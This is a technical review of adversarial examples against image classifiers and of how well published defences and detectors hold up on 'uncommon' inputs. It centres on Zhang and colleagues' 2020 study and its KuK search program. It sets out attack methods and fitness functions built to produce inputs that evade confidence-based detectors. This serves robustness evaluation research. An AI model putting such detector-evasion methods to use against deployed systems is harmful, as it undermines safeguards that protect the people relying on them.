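# Are uncommon benign and adversarial inputs harder for adversarial defences? How defence success varies with the type of input

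## Benign inputs, adversarial inputs and three kinds of defence

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled pictures. A change to a picture that is too small for a person to notice can make a neural network return a different label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They have written thousands of papers on attacks, which make such pictures, and on defences, which are meant to stop the attacks from working. They usually test a defence on ordinary photographs and the output of a few standard attacks, and have done much less work on how defences handle less common inputs.

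Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of one photograph by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, labelled the original "panda" and the altered version "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019), though the two look the same to a viewer.

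In *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020) define an input $x$ as benign if $L_M(x) = y$, where $L_M(x)$ is the label that a model $M$ assigns to $x$ and $y$ is the true label. An adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is benign and $\delta$ is a minor change, such that $L_M(x') \neq L_M(x)$ although the true label has stayed the same. A grainy or badly lit photograph is therefore benign as long as the model classifies it correctly. A clean, unaltered photograph that the model misclassifies is an ordinary mistake, neither benign nor adversarial. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that some papers count an input as adversarial without requiring that the model classified the original correctly. This choice affects the figures. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness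 of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who accepts the easiest wrong label needs to change nothing in 20% of cases.

### Distance and budget

"A minor change" needs a measure. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner describe three commonly used distances. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

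The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the greatest distance an attacker may move an input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, sets it in $L_\infty$ at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs. At 8/255, or about 0.031, each red, green and blue value may change by up to eight of the 255 steps. The budget is meant to allow only changes that do not alter the true label.

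A budget means little unless we also know which distance it limits. RobustBench also ranks models under an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 produces an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. Conversely, an attacker with the $L_2$ budget can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as 8/255.

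Four attacks are common in tests of defences. All of them use the network's gradient, which shows how a change to each pixel would affect the output.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
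- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the picture back inside the budget.
- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), looks for the smallest change that flips the label. It treats the boundary between labels as flat, steps towards it, and repeats until the answer changes. Its average change was about a fifth the size of FGSM's.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a sum of two terms, one for distance from the original and one for the wrong prediction. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), it then searches for the weighting between them that gives a good trade-off.

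### The three kinds of defence

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, distinguishes adversarial training, preprocessing of the input, and detection.

Adversarial training changes the network itself. At each round of training, an attack such as PGD alters the training pictures so as to fool the network in its current state, and the training step then adjusts the network towards the true labels of the altered pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim as

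$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights and $S$ for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Someone has to choose $S$ before training starts, and the formula promises nothing about changes outside it. Inside it the gain is real but incomplete. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on FGSM-altered handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while the network's confidence in its remaining errors still averaged 81.4%.

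Input transformation alters the picture before it reaches the network and leaves the network itself unchanged. The defender may blur or compress the picture, round off its colours, or pass it through a second network designed to clean it. An attacker tunes a perturbation to exact pixel values, so disturbing those values may destroy its effect while the panda stays recognisable. The same processing also degrades benign pictures, so the defender has to make it strong enough to disrupt the perturbation without degrading the picture too much.

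Detection defences compute a score for each input and reject the input when the score passes a threshold. The score may come, for example, from the network's confidence, its internal activations, or how much added noise changes its answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats a detector as a classifier with one extra output that means "no answer". This definition doesn't cover what happens after a rejection, such as a person looking at the picture or the system asking for another.

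### What the figures count

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so a published robust accuracy is normally an upper bound, the share of pictures that the model still labelled correctly under the attacks that were run. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run on the pictures that the model still labels correctly after the earlier ones. The RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists a network with ordinary training at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

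Detectors need other measures. The false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that a detector wrongly flags. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also raises this rate. To avoid picking a threshold, many papers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial example a more suspicious score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUC can hide poor detection at low false alarm rates. Suppose 5% of benign pictures look more suspicious than every adversarial one, and the other 95% look less suspicious. The AUC is 0.95, yet a defender who tolerates only 1% false alarms catches no attacks.

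Zhang and colleagues calculate the defence success rate by dividing the number of benign and adversarial examples that a defence identifies correctly by the total number of inputs, so the rate depends on the mix of the two. A detector that accepts 99% of benign inputs and catches 70% of adversarial ones scores 84.5% on an even mix, and 96.1% if nine inputs in ten are benign.

A detector's success rate and a classifier's robust accuracy are both percentages of inputs handled properly, but they aren't directly comparable because "properly" means different things. A detector succeeds on the altered panda by refusing to answer, whereas a classifier has to label it "panda". Tramèr's definition of robustness for detectors allows for this. The clean picture must get its correct label, and every altered version within the budget must get either the correct label or a refusal. Rejecting a clean picture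 counts as an error, since otherwise a detector that refused everything would count as perfectly robust.

Even on that strict definition, the two numbers correspond to budgets that differ by a factor of two. Tramèr proves that a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier equally robust at $\epsilon/2$. Suppose the detector is robust on a picture out to 8/255, and an attacker moves the picture by at most 4/255. If the detector accepts the altered picture, its label is right. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all pictures within 4/255 of the altered one for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is within 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 of the original, where by assumption the detector never accepts a wrong label, so its label is right too.

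The search is far too slow to run, so the proof doesn't give a practical way to build a better classifier, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, at a time when the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, which none of their papers had claimed. It is more likely that the tests were too easy.

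Averaging over attacks can make a test too easy. Suppose two attacks each fool a defence on 30% of images, with no overlap. The defence scores 70% against each attack, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60% of images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends scoring a defence against the best attack for each image.

A test can also be too easy because the attacker knows too little. In an oblivious attack, the attacker targets the undefended network, and the tester then feeds the resulting inputs to the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, knowing how it works. The detection literature also describes levels of knowledge between these two. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes an attacker with limited knowledge, who knows the type of detector but has no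 access to its architecture or training data and has to estimate it.

Carlini and colleagues regard a defence's success against oblivious attacks as a bare minimum that implies nothing about its success against later attacks. For example, defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded on every distilled network they tried. Adaptive attacks can also be badly designed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does hardly better than an oblivious one, because knowledge of the defence should help.

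### Four meanings of "uncommon"

Researchers use "uncommon", or some near synonym, for inputs that have little to do with one another.

Zhang and colleagues use "uncommon" for inputs that give an unusual combination of two confidence measures. The prediction confidence score (PCS) is the gap between the network's highest and second-highest class probabilities, so a network that gives "panda" 0.90 and "gibbon" 0.06 has a PCS of 0.84. The variation ratio for the original prediction (VRO) is the share of runs that disagree with the network's normal answer when it is run many times with random units switched off. Benign examples usually have high PCS and low VRO, while adversarial examples from standard attacks usually have the reverse. Uncommon inputs break this pattern, as when an adversarial example has high PCS and low VRO. Zhang and colleagues found that defence success was 35% lower on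 average for uncommon inputs. They note that "uncommon" means rarely produced by existing techniques, and that such data could be widespread in the real world. Whether an input is uncommon also depends on the network, and some of their uncommon inputs became common after a defence retrained the model.

An atypical sample is uncommon for its class and can occur without an attacker. A photograph of a hairless cat among thousands of furry ones would be a plausible example. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes such samples as so far from the main body of their class that a network can fit them only by memorising their labels. Researchers have a formal score for this property. Memorising these samples helps the network classify similar atypical samples in the test set.

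Dataset shift means that the images come from a different source than the training images. For example, a network trained on photographs may have to label sketches, or the same objects against other backgrounds. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes between dataset shift, entirely new kinds of object, and adversarial manipulation. RobustBench also separates natural corruptions of an image from adversarial manipulation, and scores the corruptions by average accuracy because no attacker is looking for the worst case.

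Finally, an unforeseen attack is uncommon only from the defender's point of view. Every defence comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence is claimed to withstand $L_2$ changes up to 1.5, defeating it with a small $L_\infty$ change does not refute the claim, though it may show that the system is of limited practical use. Real attackers are not bound by the threat model and can, for example, shift or rotate a picture slightly. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) note that no single distance captures all the changes a person would overlook.

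They also prove that the difficulty can be fundamental. In a simplified version of their construction, each input holds three encrypted copies of its label, and the model can store only one very long key. If the trainer knows in advance which copies the attacker can reach, the model stores the key to a copy the attacker cannot reach and is robust. If the distance is chosen after training, the attacker tampers with the one copy the model can read. The problem is artificial and does not show that photographs behave this way, but it rules out any general argument that a compact model's robustness under one distance must carry over to another.

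The categories overlap. A sketch of a hairless cat is both atypical and from a different source, and may well produce unusual confidence too. But a defence can handle one category and fail on another, so a test on one is weak evidence about the rest. The question of whether uncommon inputs are harder to defend therefore has four parts. Does a success rate measured on ordinary inputs still hold when the network's confidence is unusual for that kind of input, when the object is atypical of its class, when the picture comes from another source, and when the attacker does something the defender didn't plan for?

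## How uncommon inputs are identified and generated

To test defences on inputs with unusual confidence, Zhang and colleagues first scored ordinary benign inputs and the outputs of standard attacks on five measures of confidence, and kept the two that best separated the groups. They then wrote a search program to generate inputs with combinations of scores that standard tools had rarely produced.

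### Two ways to measure confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one probability for each class. If $p_1$ is the highest probability that model $M$ gives for input $x$, and $p_2$ the second highest, the prediction confidence score is

$$\mathrm{PCS}(x,M) = p_1 - p_2$$

A small gap suggests that the input is close to a decision boundary, where two labels are equally likely and a little noise can change the predicted label.

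PCS comes from a single run of the network, which can mislead. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the example of an input far from all the training data that a network still assigns to one class with probability 1. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely. It is normally turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input many times, and measure how much the answers vary. They prove that this approximates a Bayesian calculation, which treats each weight as a range of plausible values instead of a fixed number. Each run is like sampling one network from a family of similar ones, so the runs should agree if the training data determine the answer.

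Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, mapped the uncertainty of a dropout network trained on handwritten digits and found regions where the dropout approximation misses uncertainty that a full Bayesian calculation should capture.

The variation ratio for the original prediction turns the repeated runs into a single number:

$$\mathrm{VRO}(x,M) = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \big[\,L_{M_d^k}(x) = L_M(x)\,\big]$$

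$T$ is the number of runs, $L_{M_d^k}(x)$ is the label from the $k$-th run with dropout on, and $L_M(x)$ is the label from the normal network. The square bracket equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they don't. Zhang and colleagues used 50 runs for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 100 runs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Suppose that, without dropout, a network with three classes gives a picture scores of 0.50 for "cat", 0.38 for "dog" and 0.12 for "rabbit". The label is "cat" and PCS is 0.50 − 0.38 = 0.12. Ten runs with dropout return "dog" six times, "cat" three times and "rabbit" once. Three of the ten match the original label, so VRO is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

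An older measure, the plain variation ratio, is the share of runs that differ from the most frequent answer among the runs, here "dog", which gives 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The difference matters for catching attacks. If an attacker fools the normal network but every dropout run still returns the correct label, the plain ratio is 0, which looks like perfect certainty, while VRO is 1.

VRO can also be applied to text. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023) replaces the match-or-mismatch bracket with a distance between two texts, and samples a language model's answer five times instead of using dropout. VRO is then the average distance between the sampled answers and the original one. Across eight models and four language tasks, this version correlated with answer quality more strongly than any of the eleven other measures did in 12 of 32 cases, though the correlations were mostly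 modest. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) applies the same formula to machine-written X-ray reports.

### How well the scores separate benign from adversarial inputs

Zhang and colleagues tested LeNet-5 on MNIST, NIN and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and MobileNet on ImageNet. For each network, they report taking 9,000 test pictures that it classified correctly and altering each with FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, and BIM (the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps). The 9,000 figure is too high for CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test pictures. With accuracies of 88.2% and 86.9%, NIN and ResNet-20 classify only 8,820 and 8,690 of them correctly, so either some of the 9,000 came from outside the test set or the networks got some of them wrong.

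On the three smaller networks, both scores separated the groups almost perfectly. The AUC was at least 99.2% for PCS and at least 97.2% for VRO for every attack tested. Mutual information, another measure based on dropout runs, had an AUC between 81% and 92%. The results were weaker on MobileNet.

| Attack on MobileNet | AUC of PCS | AUC of VRO | AUC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 99.95% | 86.67% | 68.37% |
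| Carlini-Wagner | 96.80% | 84.49% | 67.35% |
| FGSM | 97.79% | 87.93% | 71.84% |
| DeepFool | 79.36% | 77.47% | 72.32% |

An AUC of 79.4% means that a random benign image has a more suspicious PCS than a random DeepFool output about one time in five. MobileNet was less sure of its correct answers to begin with, because ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of which look alike. DeepFool's outputs were also unusually confident, with an average PCS of 0.415 against 0.085 or less for the other three attacks. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why, but DeepFool's steps assume a flat decision boundary and may sometimes carry an image well past a curved one.

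### Four cells

Zhang and colleagues treat the four combinations of low and high scores as four cells. They also scored adversarial examples from two testing tools, DeepHunter and TensorFuzz. Both adapt fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs in which a tool repeatedly changes an input at random and keeps the changes that put the program into new states. The table gives the mean scores, as ranges where there were several attacks or tools.

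| Network | Benign: PCS | Benign: VRO | Attacks: PCS | Attacks: VRO | Testing tools: PCS | Testing tools: VRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.990 | 0.312 | 0.002–0.186 | 0.697–0.735 | 0.561–0.592 | 0.625–0.631 |
| NIN | 0.953 | 0.054 | 0.007–0.083 | 0.679–0.777 | 0.384–0.608 | 0.352–0.615 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.945 | 0.072 | 0.005–0.096 | 0.828–0.869 | 0.392–0.574 | 0.388–0.457 |
| MobileNet | 0.788 | 0.337 | 0.002–0.415 | 0.596–0.696 | 0.601–0.659 | 0.451–0.551 |

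On average, benign inputs have high PCS and low VRO, and attack outputs have the reverse. The other combinations give six kinds of uncommon input: benign and adversarial examples with both scores low or both scores high, benign examples with low PCS and high VRO, and adversarial examples with high PCS and low VRO. The last two kinds have the scores typical of the opposite class, so a detector that relied on these scores would misclassify them.

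VRO values can't be compared across networks. LeNet-5 recognises 99% of test digits and has an average PCS of 0.990 on benign ones, yet nearly a third of its dropout runs give a different answer from its normal one. On NIN, a less accurate network, about one run in twenty gives a different answer.

The outputs of the testing tools fall in between. Zhang and colleagues group them with the attack outputs, as low PCS and high VRO, but the figures don't fit this well. On NIN, one version of DeepHunter produced adversarial examples with a mean PCS of 0.608, a PCS variance of 0.110 and a mean VRO of 0.352. If no output had a PCS above 0.7, a mean of 0.608 would allow a variance of at most 0.056. Some of those adversarial examples must therefore have had high PCS, and probably many of these also had low VRO. So an existing tool was already producing at least some of the inputs that the study calls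 uncommon.

### Why standard attacks leave this signature

A typical attack lowers the probability of the true label step by step. When that label falls to 0.49 and another rises to 0.51, the model's answer changes and the attack stops, leaving a PCS of 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues ran all four attacks at the default settings of Foolbox, a collection of ready-made attacks, which made the attacks stop early. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) designed the attacks in *Foolbox* to look for the smallest change that fools a model, because they consider the size of that change the most comparable measure of robustness. The original FGSM takes one step of a fixed size, which may land well past the decision boundary. The Foolbox version tries to find the smallest step that flips the label, so its outputs end up just across the boundary.

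Closeness to the boundary also explains part of the high VRO, because switching off units moves the boundary slightly and can leave a nearby input on the other side. But that alone would suggest disagreement in about half the runs, and on ResNet-20 the figure is above 80%. So in most runs, the network with units switched off returns a different label, presumably the right one. The attacker's change fools the targeted network but often fails on slightly altered versions of it.

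Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, had already run what amounts to a direct test of the boundary explanation. They made two versions of BIM. One stopped as soon as the network got the label wrong, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps, well past the point where the label usually changed. They measured the network's uncertainty about each picture as the variance of its output over 50 dropout runs. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was higher for the altered picture than for the original in 83.4% of cases with the first version and 4.0% with the second. When the attack kept going, the network was usually less uncertain about the wrong answer than it had been about the right one.

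Smith and Gal give a reason to expect this. Attacks lower the probability of the current label or raise that of a chosen one, which tends to make the prediction less spread out. Mutual information measures how much the dropout runs disagree, and it can't exceed the entropy (the spread) of their averaged prediction, so the runs have to agree when that prediction is confident.

However, the theorem concerns the average over dropout runs, while PCS comes from the normal network alone. An attack can therefore make the normal network give a wrong answer with very high confidence without making the dropout runs agree on it, which produces an adversarial example with both scores high.

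The "usual" signature of an adversarial example depends heavily on the attack's settings. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, the parameter $\kappa$ controls how confident the model must be in the wrong answer. An attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible change can make a larger one. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, 2023) describes other attacks that target the confidence score itself, whether or not the label is right.

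### The search program

Zhang and colleagues' program KuK ("to Know the UnKnown") generates uncommon inputs with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidates, then combines and alters the best ones to make the next generation. It needs no gradients. The user supplies a benign picture as the seed, the network, a version of the network with dropout turned on, and the kind of uncommon input wanted.

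KuK first makes 100 copies of the seed and adds different random noise to each. It never shifts or rotates a picture, because later mixing pixels from two differently shifted pictures could produce something no person would recognise. It then scores every copy with a fitness function and stops if one meets the target. Otherwise it draws two random groups from the population and takes the fittest picture from each. It swaps pixels between these two at random positions to make a new picture, and adds a little white noise. The cycle runs for at most 50 generations. With 100 pictures per generation and 100 dropout runs per picture, one seed and one target can require about half a million runs of the network.

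The thresholds come from the mean scores in the table above. High PCS means above 0.7, since benign inputs average at least 0.788. Low PCS means below 0.3, which is a compromise because most attack outputs average below 0.1 but DeepFool on MobileNet averages 0.415. Low VRO means below 0.4, and high VRO means above 0.6. Inputs with a PCS between 0.3 and 0.7 or a VRO between 0.4 and 0.6 belong to no cell.

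The fitness functions work in stages, because lowering PCS tends to raise VRO and the two are hard to move the same way at once. To get both scores low, the function is

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} -\mathrm{PCS}(x) & \text{while every picture has PCS above } 0.3 \\ [\mathrm{PCS}(x) < 0.3] - \mathrm{VRO}(x) & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

To find pictures with both scores low, the program first rewards only a lower PCS. Once at least one picture has a PCS below 0.3, it also rewards a lower VRO. Every picture with a PCS below 0.3 then gets 1 point, and VRO never exceeds 1, so a picture that meets the PCS condition never scores below one that doesn't. To find pictures with both scores high, the program raises PCS until at least one picture passes 0.7, then maximises $[\mathrm{PCS}(x) > 0.7] + \mathrm{VRO}(x)$, where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

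Adversarial examples with high PCS and low VRO take three stages:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} -\mathrm{PCS}(x) & \text{while all pictures are benign} \\ \mathrm{AE}(x) + \mathrm{PCS}(x) & \text{once some are adversarial, while none has PCS above } 0.7 \\ \mathrm{AE}(x) + [\mathrm{PCS}(x) > 0.7] - \mathrm{VRO}(x) & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

$\mathrm{AE}(x)$ is 1 for an adversarial picture and 0 otherwise. The first stage moves the picture towards the decision boundary, as an ordinary attack does. The second moves it further from the boundary on the wrong side, and the $\mathrm{AE}$ term penalises any picture that returns to the correct label. The third searches for a picture on which the dropout runs also give the same wrong label.

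For benign examples with low PCS and high VRO, the program gives the same kind of bonus for keeping the correct label. It lowers PCS below 0.3 and then raises VRO.

### What the search produced

Zhang and colleagues ran KuK on 200 seeds for each network, once for each of the four targets.

| Network | Both low: benign | Both low: adversarial | Both high: benign | Both high: adversarial | Low PCS, high VRO: benign | High PCS, low VRO: adversarial | Total |
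|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 124 | 18 | 130 | 46 | 172 | 1 | 491 |
| NIN | 176 | 22 | 10 | 184 | 58 | 165 | 615 |
| ResNet-20 | 168 | 32 | 11 | 181 | 67 | 93 | 552 |
| MobileNet | 83 | 5 | 70 | 11 | 152 | 74 | 395 |

The search succeeded in 2,053 of 3,200 attempts. It found inputs with both scores low for all 200 seeds on ResNet-20 and 198 on NIN, but for only 88 on MobileNet. On every network, most of these inputs were benign, and the paper concludes that low VRO is the better mark of a benign input. Inputs with both scores high were mostly adversarial on NIN and ResNet-20 and mostly benign on LeNet-5 and MobileNet.

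Many of the inputs had extreme scores. The 184 adversarial examples on NIN with both scores high had an average PCS of 0.922 and an average VRO of 0.910, so the normal network was nearly certain of a wrong label, while about nine in ten dropout runs gave a different one. On MobileNet, the inputs with both scores low were only just under the limits of 0.3 for PCS and 0.4 for VRO, with the benign ones averaging 0.234 and 0.348. The paper argues that the choice of thresholds makes little difference to these results, which is convincing for NIN and ResNet-20 but less so for MobileNet.

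KuK found only one adversarial example with high PCS and low VRO on LeNet-5, probably because its search was limited to 50 generations of random noise. An experiment by Feinman and colleagues, also with a LeNet network on MNIST, suggests that such digits are less rare than this. When they ran BIM past the decision boundary, about 39% of the altered digits were no more uncertain than the originals, although their measure isn't identical to VRO. BIM uses the gradient to choose how to change an input, whereas KuK has to find useful changes by trial.

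Benign inputs make up 87% of the uncommon set on LeNet-5 and 40% on NIN, while the common set is half benign and half adversarial on every network. Part of any gap in defence success between common and uncommon inputs may come from this difference in mix. The uncommon inputs are also fewer and less varied. The 615 on NIN come from at most 200 pictures, and only from seeds on which the search succeeded.

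### How much noise, and how uncommon

Zhang and colleagues let KuK change any pixel value by up to 0.3 on all three datasets. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is about 76 of the 255 steps in an image file. This limit is common for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but it is almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and about nineteen times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet.

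The common adversarial examples came from attacks that look for the smallest change that works. In the experiment by Feinman and colleagues, BIM stopped at the boundary had moved CIFAR-10 pictures by an average $L_2$ distance of 0.48. KuK can change each of the 3,072 values in such a picture by up to 0.3, which allows a distance of up to 16.6. The distance it actually moved them is not reported. But the uncommon inputs may well differ from the common ones in the amount of noise as well as in their confidence scores. If a defence does worse on them, as several did, either difference could be the cause. A fairer comparison would match each uncommon input with a common one altered by the same amount.

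Heavy noise can also make the labels unreliable. KuK counts a picture as adversarial when the network's prediction changes, assuming that the true label has not. That assumption is safe at 8/255, but at 0.3 a small CIFAR-10 picture can become so grainy that a person would also be unsure what it shows. The paper describes no check with human viewers.

The word "uncommon" refers only to what existing tools produce, and the study did not measure how often such data turn up in ordinary use. Some kinds clearly do, such as the handwritten digits Smith and Gal describe that could be either a 1 or a 7. A network that reads one of these correctly may still give the two classes similar probabilities, so PCS is low without any attack. Some unaltered photographs in the "common" set also had low scores. On MobileNet, the benign inputs had a mean PCS of 0.788 with a variance of 0.082, but the variance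 could not have exceeded 0.019 if every photograph had scored above 0.7. Some of them must therefore have fallen outside the cell that is supposed to be typical of benign inputs.

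## The 2020 test of seven defences on uncommon inputs

Zhang and colleagues ran published defences on two sets of inputs for each network. The common set had 18,000 inputs: 9,000 benign examples and 9,000 outputs of the four standard attacks. They chose those outputs from 36,000 per network and don't explain how. The uncommon set held everything KuK had found, which came to 615 inputs for NIN, 552 for ResNet-20, 491 for LeNet-5 and 395 for MobileNet.

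Three of the seven defences are detectors: a binary classifier, mutation-based detection, and feature squeezing, which compares the network's outputs on a picture and on simplified copies of it. Defensive distillation and label smoothing retrain the network. Input transformation and pixel deflection process the picture before the network classifies it. Some defences suit small pictures and others suit ImageNet, so only mutation-based detection ran on all four networks. The table gives success rates in per cent, first on common inputs and then on uncommon ones.

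| Defence | NIN | ResNet-20 | LeNet-5 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | 94.4 → 25.5 | 95.8 → 15.9 | 98.6 → 30.3 | – |
| Mutation-based detection | 97.5 → 5.5 | 98.5 → 10.1 | 97.0 → 39.0 | 86.5 → 54.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 90.5 → 66.3 | 88.1 → 63.7 | 97.3 → 32.7 | – |
| Defensive distillation | 93.0 → 78.6 | 91.3 → 77.3 | 98.5 → 96.3 | – |
| Label smoothing | 93.6 → 76.2 | 92.1 → 74.8 | 98.1 → 93.4 | – |
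| Input transformation | – | – | – | 70.2 → 66.0 |
| Pixel deflection | – | – | – | 78.2 → 68.8 |

Defence success falls in all 18 comparisons, by between 2.2 percentage points (distillation on LeNet-5) and 92.0 points (mutation-based detection on NIN). The average success rate over the 18 comparisons falls from 92.2% to 54.2%, a drop of 38.0 points, or 41% of the starting rate. The abstract gives the average fall as 35%, probably from averaging within each network and then across the four networks, which gives 35.7 points.

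A single average describes these results poorly because the losses were so uneven. The average loss was 70 points in the seven comparisons that tested the binary classifier or mutation-based detection, and 18 points in the other eleven. Eight of those eleven had losses below 18 points.

The paper's introduction misstates one of these results. For mutation-based detection on NIN, it gives bypass rates of 97.5% for uncommon inputs and 5.5% for common ones. In the results table, those figures are the defence's success rates on common and uncommon inputs respectively. The correct bypass rates are 94.5% for uncommon inputs and 2.5% for common ones, so the error doesn't change the direction of the finding.

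### How the two worst-hit detectors work

For the binary classifier, Zhang and colleagues cite *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (Gong, Wang and Ku, 2017). Gong and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, made an adversarial version of every training picture, and trained a second network to tell the adversarial pictures from the originals. This detector was over 99% accurate on new pictures from the same attack, but it did not carry over well to other attacks. A detector trained on FGSM outputs with a budget of 0.03 caught 99.97% of adversarial test pictures at that budget, but only 0.3% at a budget of 0.01. Detectors trained on FGSM also failed on JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, and detectors trained on JSMA failed on FGSM.

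That detector takes images as input. Zhang and colleagues, who call theirs a binary activation classifier, describe it as trained on the network's logits, the raw scores that the last layer turns into probabilities. They either adapted the method or described it wrongly. This matters because a detector trained on logits will probably learn something close to PCS, while one trained on pixels could fail on KuK's inputs for another reason, since random noise doesn't look like the output of a gradient attack.

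Mutation-based detection borrows an idea from software engineering, where testers plant small bugs in a program to find out whether its tests catch them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, made small random changes to a network and counted how often the label of a picture changed. For a set $F$ of mutated networks, the label change rate of an input $x$ is

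$$\varsigma(x) = \frac{|\{f_i \in F : f_i(x) \neq f(x)\}|}{|F|}$$

where $f$ is the original network. This is the VRO formula with mutated networks in place of dropout runs. One type of mutation multiplies the weights of a few units by −1. Wang and colleagues kept only the mutants with at least 90% of the original's test accuracy, so that the decision boundary moved only slightly. On a CIFAR-10 network with 7,914 units, they changed between 0.3% and 0.7% of the units. At the middle setting, the label changed in 5% of mutants for benign pictures and in 22% to 48% for the outputs of the five attacks.

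They explain this by the closeness of most attack outputs to the decision boundary.

The detector doesn't use a fixed number of mutants. It runs the picture through one mutant after another and updates a ratio:

$$R = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}$$

Here $n$ is the number of mutants so far and $z$ is the number that changed the label. The values $p_0$ and $p_1$ lie just above and just below the detector's threshold for the label change rate. A small ratio is evidence that the input is adversarial. With both error rates set at 5%, the detector flags the input when the ratio drops to 0.053 and accepts it when the ratio reaches 19.

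On the CIFAR-10 network, the threshold was about 6%, so each label change multiplies the ratio by 0.82 and each unchanged label multiplies it by 1.013. If a picture's label changes in 40% of mutants, the detector flags it after about 40 mutants. If the label never changes, the detector accepts the picture after about 230.

With this method, Wang and colleagues caught 90.6% of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 26% of benign ones, a success rate of about 82% on an even mix of the two. Zhang and colleagues report 97.5% and 98.5% for common inputs on their two CIFAR-10 networks. The two studies used different networks and different attacks. Wang and colleagues ran FGSM with a fixed step, whereas Zhang and colleagues used Foolbox's default settings, which stop the attack as soon as the label changes. The resulting inputs lie close to the decision boundary, so they are the easiest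 to catch for a detector that looks for inputs there. Part of the 92-point fall may therefore come from a very high starting rate on common inputs.

### What a single threshold would score

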